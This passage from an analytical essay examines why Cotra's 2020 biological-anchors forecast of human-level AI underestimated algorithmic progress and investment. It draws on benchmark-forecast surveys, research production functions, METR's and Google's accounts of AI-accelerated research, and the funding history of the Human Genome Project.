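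Cotra's mistake was reasonable. She took the best direct measurement available and treated it with the scepticism that careful forecasters usually apply to narrow benchmarks. But she adjusted only toward slower progress. A forecaster could have argued just as well that progress would speed up as the field attracted more money and talent every year.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the actual rate of algorithmic progress have risen since Crox's comparison. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, an essay from May 2025, explains that Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year measures the fall in the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss. The essay's guess for overall algorithmic progress, including gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out, is closer to 4.5 times a year. It also guesses that progress on loss alone had fallen below 3 times a year.

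Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that software improves about sixfold a year. They start with a single capability scale built from many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's version of such a scale, the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues then use a statistical analysis to estimate how much of the improvement came from more training compute, and attribute the rest to better software.

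The estimate of software progress is the gain left over after subtracting compute's contribution, so it is sensitive to how large that contribution is. If training compute grows fourfold a year and explains half of the 0.6 units, the other half is equivalent to another fourfold increase in compute, so software improved fourfold. If compute explains a third of the gain, the rest is equivalent to two fourfold increases, so software improved 16-fold a year. If compute explains two-thirds, software improved twofold.

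| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | Computation to train a human-level AI | 1.3 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Computation to match AlexNet on images | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox | Computation to reach a given pretraining loss | 3 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, 2025 | Computation to do useful work such as programming | 4.5 |
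| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Computation to reach a given score across benchmarks | 6 |

Companies have better data than outsiders, and Anthropic's data supports the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. A comparison with Grok 4 gives a rough check. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, while most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26. A 2026 Claude model that outperforms Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute or less implies at least a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency in about a year.

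The check is rough because it compares two companies, and one of them may have been better at training models in both years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" Claude models, and the strongest ones may still have used more compute, as the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

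### Selection bias

All estimates that rely on published models are vulnerable to selection bias. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, an analyst has to know how much extra compute improves a model by itself, and usually estimates this by comparing larger and smaller models from the same year. This works only if the developers of large and small models have equally good algorithms.

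A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds one point to a capability score. A large developer trains on four times as much compute as a small one and has algorithms that are twice as good, so its model scores three points higher. An analyst who sees only the difference in compute attributes all three points to its two doublings, or 1.5 points each. The next year the large developer quadruples its compute and makes its algorithms four times as efficient, which adds four points. The analyst attributes three of those points to compute and the remaining one to two-thirds of a doubling from algorithms, which is a gain of about 1.6 times instead of the actual fourfold.

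Now suppose the large developer's algorithms are half as good as the small one's. Its model scores only one point higher, so a doubling of compute seems to be worth half a point. When the large developer's score rises four points the next year, the analyst credits one point to compute and the other three to six doublings in the quality of its algorithms, a 64-fold improvement.

The published estimates could be wrong in either direction. Rich companies hire many of the best researchers, which would make the estimates too low. But developers who are short of chips have the strongest reason to economise, and small models attract attention mainly when they are unusually efficient, both of which would make the estimates too high. Experiments that train old and new methods side by side avoid this problem, and their results are weak evidence that the threefold figure is too high.

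Company figures can overstate algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses at the method behind rumours that laboratories improve their algorithms tenfold a year. A laboratory estimates how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match its new model, then divides that by the compute the new model used. In Davidson's made-up example, the new model takes 3 × 10^25 operations and the old algorithms would have needed 10^26, a gain of about three times. But the new model is larger than last year's, and the new algorithms may have a greater advantage at larger sizes. If the laboratory trained a model with the new algorithms on last year's budget of 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. The bias is small if laboratories measure at least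 once a year, and it grows with the time between measurements.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they account for 85% of the error in the growth rate in Cotra's model. If they improve by a factor of 1.7 a year, the rate in Hernandez and Brown's data, they account for about half. They remain the largest source of the error unless the true rate is lower than every rate in the table except the one Cotra assumed.

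The rate has also not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed data OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The models' error in predicting the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year, on a logarithmic scale, from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss alone doesn't show whether better algorithms or more compute caused the change, but a forecaster who in 2020 assumed a constant rate could not have allowed for it.

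### Objections to the model and to its defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought the method was unsound because he saw no connection between the anchors and the computation AI would actually need. He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as the aeroplane changed what engines could do. He thought that if the current paradigm wasn't going to produce human-level AI until the 2050s, many people would look for a new one and would probably find it sooner. He therefore expected human-level AI earlier than Cotra did, whether it came from the current paradigm or a new one.

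Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction and mostly wrong about the reason. Scaling has continued to work in a roughly predictable way, and no replacement for deep learning has appeared. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

Critics of Alexander's defence reply that averaging helps when several sound methods give slightly different answers, but cannot correct estimates that come from an unsound method. If the process that produced the anchors could also produce a serious estimate based on nematodes, the agreement among the middle estimates may be luck, and Alexander concedes this is possible.

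The critics' second complaint concerns reasoning models, which use more computation on each problem. GPT-5 took only about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over twice as many as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as many as the one before. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. To the critics, reasoning models were just the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had predicted. Others replied that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so the method gives a one-time gain without changing the relation between compute and capability.

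The later record fits the idea of a one-time gain quite well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) wrote in late 2026 that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but that neither company's rate had doubled a second time. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later. If so, Cotra's framework can count reasoning models as a burst of algorithmic progress after the fact, but nobody could have predicted their arrival from the trend in image recognition.

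Nostalgebraist had also criticised the original report. He argued that, for all its elaborate structure, it rested on one assumption, that Moore's Law (the steady improvement of computer chips) would continue. With enough cheap computation, even simulating the whole of evolution becomes feasible, so the assumption almost guarantees that human-level AI arrives at some point. Alexander answers that Moore's Law ended up mattering little. But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms deserved even less trust because Cotra had taken it from one study of image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to be the largest error in the growth rates.

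Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, made the most practical criticism, which was that Cotra had treated the improvement in algorithms and the fall in computing prices as single fixed values. In the simple version of the model above, varying the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 3 times a year moves the date from 2042 to 2033. If Cotra had included this uncertainty, she would have seen where to spend more time. Her model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

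Human-level AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so when Alexander writes that her date is twenty years late, he is comparing it with present opinion. None of these critics mention this weakness. Only the growth rates in his comparison can be checked against measurements. The case against her date depends on how far today's forecasters have corrected their own errors.

### Forecasts made after the spending was public

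By late 2025 anyone who followed AI knew that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If the experts' only mistake had been failing to foresee investment, their short-range forecasts should have improved.

One test is the 2025 expert panel, which was asked between 20 November and 20 December what share of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, the best AI would solve. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

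OpenAI had already paid for the computation behind GPT-5.2 by the time most of the experts answered, so their view of future budgets cannot explain their error. They underestimated the results of money already spent. They may have been wrong about algorithms, or about how capability responds to compute. They may also have failed to notice how quickly scores on similar tests had been rising.

The panel's forecasts of investment were also modest. The median expert expected the power capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, which is within the International Energy Agency's projections. AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a single year, but the two growth rates are hard to compare, because newer chips do more work with the same power and most of these data centres also serve other purposes.

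The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best four models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the record is the best score among several strong models, which makes a lucky result more likely. Still, the question will now resolve at 33% or higher, and the panel had expected a gain of three problems to take years.

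The forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey did much better on benchmarks. There were 421 of them, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its followers on social media. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Cotra took part and came third. At the start of the year they predicted the best scores at its end, with these median results, according to Epoch AI:

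| Benchmark | Early score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was a little high, one was somewhat low, and only the security forecast was far off. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. This raised the starting point to 71.7% on the software test and 24% on the mathematics test, and probably helped people who answered late. Some people who guessed too low on security had not extrapolated the trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

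This shows that people could foresee AI progress over one year without knowing what caused it. Extending a line of benchmark scores includes the effects of spending and algorithms together, with no need to separate them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Good short-range forecasts therefore do little to settle the long-range dispute, since two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what they mean for human-level AI.

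The same forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, expecting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, when it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also said they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in the year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion.

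These forecasters expected very fast progress and were about right, but they still underestimated what customers would pay by nearly half. Revenue is not investment, but it makes investors more willing to fund the next round of chips. This suggests that a forecaster in 2025 could predict AI's capabilities well and still underestimate the money that would follow.

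## Whether money also buys better algorithms

Cotra's model assumed that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, regardless of spending. But better algorithms come from salaried researchers who test their ideas on expensive chips, so a company that spends more may get better methods as well as larger training runs. If so, part of her error about algorithms was an error about investment. The size of that part depends on how much additional research speeds up progress, which economists model with a standard equation.

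### The research production function

*new knowledge per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ*

Here *A* is the existing stock of knowledge. For AI, a natural measure of it is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computation a developer needs than before to reach the same performance. *R* is research effort, including both equipment and people, and θ is a constant that reflects how fertile the field is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the discoveries. Economists usually expect a lower value because rival teams often try the same idea at the same time. At 0.5, doubling the effort produces only 1.4 times as many discoveries. Someone who believes strictly that ideas limit progress would put λ close to zero.

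The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. Above zero, existing knowledge helps researchers find more. Below zero, it hurts, because they have already made the easy discoveries. The important threshold is 1, which is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*:

*yearly growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)*

If φ equals 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth forever. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain each year as *A* rises. This is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find. A field in that position can sustain exponential progress only by spending more and more on research.

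### What steady progress in chips cost

The best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so steadily that the trend looked like a fact of nature. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers behind this growth by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, maintaining the same growth rate took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributed about an eighteenth as much to it.

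From 1971 to 2014, density rose roughly three million-fold, or about 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If there was no duplication (λ = 1), the equation gives a φ of about 0.8.

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,100-fold over the whole period, according to the same equation, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. Someone who extended the line in 1971 without considering budgets would have been right, but only because companies kept raising them.

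Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI algorithms, but two cases show how much they matter. Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year for five years. The threefold rate is the Epoch AI figure used in the comparison with Cotra's assumption of 1.3. The table again does not account for duplication.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Growth in effort needed for threefold yearly progress | Average yearly progress with effort held flat | Share of Cotra's algorithmic error due to rising effort |
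|---|---|---|---|
| About 5, as in chips | 1.24 times a year | 2.1 times | 42% |
| 1 | 3 times a year | 1.5 times | 87% |

In the lower row, algorithms would have improved at close to Cotra's rate if research budgets had stayed flat, so most of her error came from misjudging investment. In the upper row, more than half of her error would remain even with flat budgets.

AI probably lies somewhere between the rows. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. In the formula Tadepalli borrowed, software progress rises with research compute to the power 0.45. If research took a constant share of Anthropic's compute spending, its research effort would therefore grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, before counting any new staff. Rising effort would then account for about 70% of Cotra's algorithmic error, or about half if duplication is heavy (λ = 0.5). But one fast-growing company doesn't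 represent the field well, and companies also learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff. The figures show only that the investment share could easily be large.

### Advances that needed large compute

Some evidence comes from the history of particular methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, describes how a University of Chicago team sorted improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models, while compute-dependent ones help only at scale and do little for small models or even harm them.

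The team checked some of these on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of full size. For each method, they estimated how much more computation the model would need to reach the same pretraining loss without it. Together, three compute-independent improvements had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much computation. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, another improvement gives the model a better way to represent word order, and the third makes attention, the Transformer's way of relating words to one another, run faster on chips.

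Multi-query attention shows how a useful method can look worthless on a small budget. It reduces the memory a model needs, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, for which memory was not a constraint. It also brought no gain in training computation in the Chicago team's comparison. Developers of much larger models later adopted it because memory had become a serious constraint.

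The Transformer is by far the largest gain in Josephson's account. He estimates it at 10 to 50 times at large scale and classes it as compute-dependent. He credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the historical gain, which seems too high on a logarithmic scale. If the Transformer gave 10 to 50 times and the three improvements that needed less compute gave 3.5 times, those three supply roughly a quarter to a third of the combined gain on that scale.

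The experiment was also small. The team tested one model size and relied on the published literature to judge what happens at others. They measured only loss and left out reinforcement learning and every technique that improves a model after pretraining.

### The Transformer was cheap to find

An advance can take little compute to discover even if it needs a lot to be most useful, as the Transformer shows. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, Google researchers trained their largest model for three and a half days on eight graphics cards. That is 672 chip-hours, which would cost less than $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour. The model beat the best existing systems at translating English into German. In the experiment Epoch AI described, the Transformer was already six times as efficient as the older LSTM at a scale that is tiny by modern standards. AlexNet had needed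 even fewer chip-hours to train.

These are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that money buys algorithms. The cost of a published run somewhat understates the real cost, because it leaves out earlier failed attempts and researchers' salaries. But even a hundred times the Transformer's training cost would have been a small sum for Google, and many university groups could have afforded it.

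The scheduling and planning software in Hernandez and Brown's data is another counterexample. It became nearly twice as fast every year for two decades, with budgets far smaller than those of the AI boom.

Still, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and most of it appeared only because companies later paid for training runs thousands of times larger.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of ingenuity making up for a lack of money. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on full H100s, about eleven times as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's run cost less than $6 million.

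DeepSeek saved computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the network for each word. It also compressed the information that attention has to store and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision.

Josephson concludes that a company short of chips can make real progress through better methods, but the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent, so they work best at a scale that a poorer developer could not reach. DeepSeek was poor only compared with its richest rivals. Its 2.8 million chip-hours were over 4,000 times what the largest Transformer of 2017 needed, and its own cost figure left out its earlier research and experiments.

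The case counts more against the claim that a bigger budget always produces better algorithms. Meta had far more chips but used a conventional design, perhaps because a company with plenty of computing power can reasonably prefer a simple model that it knows will train.

### What experiments cost

Companies behave as though experiments matter a great deal. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, leaving around $4.5 billion for everything else.

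Running a hundred H100s for a week costs about $34,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If OpenAI had spent a tenth of that $4.5 billion on tests of this size, it could have run more than 13,000 of them, while a university department could afford a handful.

Josephson and Davidson disagree about whether algorithmic progress depends on growing compute budgets. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models, and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer frontier-scale runs are now possible. Josephson accepts this but thinks the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but it takes more compute than almost anyone could have used a few years earlier, and it is probably large enough to reveal many advances that depend on compute. If Josephson is right, Davidson's observation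 is consistent with the view that money buys better algorithms, because growing budgets keep "small" experiments informative.

This does not mean that most of the money was well spent. Researchers may run thousands of tests because chips are available and learn little from the last few thousand, as a low λ would imply.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

The effect of extra money also depends on whether computation can stand in for people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the simplest model, known as Cobb–Douglas:

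*research output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)*

In this version, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people in relevant occupations and *A* is general productivity. Under standard economic assumptions, α equals the share of an industry's income that goes to equipment instead of wages, which is about 0.20 for US research organisations. Douglas and Verstyuk found that annual counts of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while computing power has doubled about every two. A compute exponent of 0.20 accounts for this fivefold difference in doubling times.

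With an exponent of 0.20, a hundredfold increase in computation would raise output only 2.5 times, compared with eight times under Tadepalli's 0.45. Their history also gives little evidence that funding was important. Almost all the growth in *K* came from falling prices, and the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply, don't stand out in their data.

But the model describes the industry's past better than it describes today's frontier developers. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, which they doubt because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers or patents. Their method would also give a very different exponent for a frontier developer. Hardware is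 roughly half or more of the cost of developing a frontier model, so α would also be roughly half or more.

Cobb–Douglas also assumes a particular, middling degree of substitution between chips and people. A more general formula lets it vary:

*research effort = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

When ρ is above zero, chips and researchers are substitutes, and a company can largely make up for a shortage of staff by buying more chips. When ρ is below zero they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. With equal weights (*s* = 0.5), multiplying computation by a hundred with the same staff raises effort about 30-fold if ρ is 0.5 and tenfold under Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is −1, effort almost doubles, and adding more computation could never raise it beyond double.

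In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which makes each realistic experiment need more compute, the two became complements. The data covered only four companies over about ten years, and the result depended on that one modelling choice.

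### When AI does some of the research

AI systems that do research work would change this, because a company could then buy researchers' labour in the form of computation.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. On this one task, at least, chips and AI labour could not replace a good human idea.

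AI can speed up a laboratory without having original ideas, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

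The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

METR's finding excludes training compute, but Anthropic's money also buys other things. Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to research compute. By the formula above, a fourfold rise in research compute speeds up software progress 1.9 times with no extra staff, which is nearly all of the speedup METR measured. If METR's split is right, money still matters because Anthropic has to pay for the chips that run its AI assistants. The same money would have bought much less help from the weaker models of 2024, so better models also explain some of the acceleration.

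Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly due to automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But automation also costs money, so it is hard to separate from investment when asking what forecasters missed.

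Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far. In the production function, this would mean either that φ is not far below 1 or that research effort is growing fast enough to hide the diminishing returns.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and greater organisational investment.

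Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, gave more credit to AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) summarises an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI wrote most of the code in 91% of the company's code changes in September, up from about 44% in April, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

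The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort just to keep a steady pace, as chipmakers did to sustain Moore's law. AI assistance could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor, while the pace stays steady. The company may also have had reason to be cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so both accounts describe a laboratory with rapidly growing resources.

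### Data that would separate the explanations

Spending has grown as algorithms have improved, but this alone cannot show which caused which. Amodei has argued that better algorithms also increase spending, because when a better method makes training cheaper, companies spend more on training to get a smarter model, which is worth so much.

Steady algorithmic progress during a spending boom is equally ambiguous. It could mean that progress is limited by ideas and the extra money made no difference, or that the money was needed to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. The estimates in the last section rise from 1.7 times a year to six, but they measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that larger budgets sped up progress.

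A useful dataset would list each company's research staff, experimental computation and algorithmic efficiency by year. Measuring that efficiency would require retraining old and new methods side by side at several sizes, since a single size hides the gains that depend on compute. Records of how researchers found each advance would also help, especially the scale at which it first showed an advantage and how many attempts failed before it. If most important advances first appeared in tests that used little computation, after few failures, as the Transformer's published run suggests, then Cotra's error was mainly about algorithms.

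The best evidence would come from a change in budgets unrelated to how promising the science looks. Export controls come close to providing one. Josephson expects them to slow the discovery of major compute-dependent advances without stopping progress. If Chinese developers' algorithms kept improving as fast as American ones through several years of restricted access, that would suggest that extra research spending does little to improve algorithms. However, this test is flawed because Chinese developers can copy methods that richer American companies paid to find.

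Much of the other data is inside the companies. METR's team saw Anthropic's staffing and training compute figures, as well as performance results for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

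## What funding bought in genome sequencing

Genome sequencing allows a more direct test of the effect of funding than AI does, because the US government published its annual spending and, from 2001, the cost of sequencing a genome. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in an organism's complete DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. In the 1980s, biologists disagreed about whether reading them all was practical or worth the price. Their forecasts included budgets, unlike those in the AI surveys.

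### The $3 billion forecast

Walter Gilbert, who had invented one of the two main sequencing methods, estimated the cost of sequencing the human genome at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how the project won its funding, describes the meeting. Laboratories around the world were sequencing about 2 million bases a year, and at that pace the full genome would take a thousand years. Gilbert proposed a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years, which at $1 a base would cost about $3 billion. The geneticist David Botstein warned that researchers would become "indentured" to mindless work, and the audience applauded him.

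A National Research Council committee estimated the cost more carefully in *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). A skilled worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year at a cost of about $100,000, or $1 to $2 a base. The longest stretch of human DNA sequenced by then was 150,000 bases, or 0.005% of the genome. The committee advised against starting large-scale sequencing with existing methods. It recommended spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, first on maps of the genome and better technology, and then on the sequencing itself. It expected the same money to cover work five times as complex in each successive five-year period.

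Fifteen years at $200 million a year also comes to $3 billion, but the match with Gilbert's figure is a coincidence. Gilbert's estimate covered only sequencing, at 1986 rates. The committee also budgeted for maps, data centres and the genomes of simpler organisms, and it counted on sequencing becoming far cheaper.

Botstein, by then a member of the committee, had drawn up options based on the explicit assumption that funding would limit the speed of the work. The project would end in 2000 with $200 million a year, or in 2025 with $50 million a year. Counting from 1988, quadrupling the annual budget cuts the time from 37 years to 12, which implies an elasticity of speed with respect to funding of about 0.8.

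The cost estimates were less solid than they looked. Cook-Deegan explains that the only way to estimate costs was to guess how many people could work productively on each task. Leroy Hood, a pioneer of automated sequencing, sat on all three of the official panels that produced estimates, so the panels' agreement is weak evidence that the estimates were right. Politics also influenced the figures. One participant in the early planning argued that the budget had to be at least $50 million to $100 million a year to get the attention of Congress, but small enough not to threaten other research. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment refused to project costs beyond five years.

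Many biologists thought the project was a poor use of money, however quickly it could be finished. In a letter to the acting head of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Rechsteiner (1990), a biochemist at the University of Utah, called it "mediocre science and terrible science policy". He asked how anyone knew it would take only fifteen years, and calculated that $200 million would pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants. In *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, Utz counts 55 people at 33 institutions who wrote similar letters. All of them objected to the cost, and some argued that most of the genome was "junk" that did not need to be sequenced.

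### What the project spent and delivered

The NIH and the Department of Energy ran the American part of the project together. The Department of Energy's *Budget* gives their combined spending in millions of dollars, without adjusting for inflation.

| Fiscal year | US spending | Fiscal year | US spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 27.9 | 1996 | 243.2 |
| 1989 | 46.7 | 1997 | 266.8 |
| 1990 | 86.7 | 1998 | 303.8 |
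| 1991 | 134.8 | 1999 | 315.6 |
| 1992 | 164.2 | 2000 | 360.6 |
| 1993 | 169.1 | 2001 | 394.8 |
| 1994 | 190.3 | 2002 | 434.3 |
| 1995 | 222.5 | 2003 | 437.0 |

The committee had recommended $200 million a year by the project's third year. Spending didn't pass that amount until 1995, and adjusted for inflation it probably didn't match the recommendation until about 1998, when Congress began doubling the whole NIH budget.

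The project finished two and a half years early anyway. In April 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH that led the work, announced the project's completion in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome at 99.99% accuracy. The project's leaders had told Congress that it would end in 2005 and cost $3 billion in 1991 dollars, but it cost $2.7 billion.

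Human sequencing took only a small fraction of that money. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, pilot grants for large-scale human sequencing began only in 1996. By then the US had spent about $970 million since 1990, mostly on maps, tools and other organisms. *Personalised Medicine*, a review article, cites an NHGRI estimate that sequencing a second human genome with 2003 technology would have cost up to $50 million.

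The early spending on tools seems to have worked. By November 2002 the project's centres could sequence more than 1.4 billion bases a year for less than 9 cents per finished base, against targets of 500 million bases and 25 cents. The Energy Department's own sequencing centre had planned in the late 1990s on a cost of 20 cents in 2003. The cost had fallen at least 11- to 22-fold from $1 to $2 in 1988, or about 18- to 35-fold after inflation. The committee had asked for two successive fivefold improvements, or 25-fold in total, so its forecast of the technology was about right. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* gives a starting cost of $10 a base, which would make the improvement more than a hundredfold, but the committee's lower figure comes from people doing the work at the time.

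The result was good partly because the managers revised their goals as they went along and declared the job complete with nearly 400 gaps that existing methods could not close. Other researchers filled the last of these gaps in 2022. Still, experts who assumed a budget and steady improvement in a known method came close on both cost and date.

### What Celera changed

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the leading maker of sequencing machines founded a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome in about three years for roughly $300 million. Celera planned to skip most of the mapping, break the whole genome into random fragments, sequence their ends, and use computers to work out how they overlapped. The public project was sequencing large pieces whose positions it already knew, which was slower but made the sequence easier to assemble.

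The public project's leaders responded in October 1998 with a plan to finish in 2003 instead of 2005 and to produce a rough draft first. They finished the draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to the Department of Energy, and announced it jointly with Celera.

Competition from Celera hardly affected the American budget, which grew 4% in 1999 and 14% in 2000, much as it had before. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, put in more money, but US managers gained speed mostly by concentrating work in a few large centres and buying the new machines that Celera was also using. Competition therefore brought the date forward by about two years at little extra public cost, which a forecast based only on spending would have missed.

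Celera's $300 million is a poor guide to what the public project should have cost, because the company used the public data in its own assembly and did not have to pay for the decade of maps and tools behind that data. The $300 million was also new investment in the field, though it does not appear in the government's accounts.

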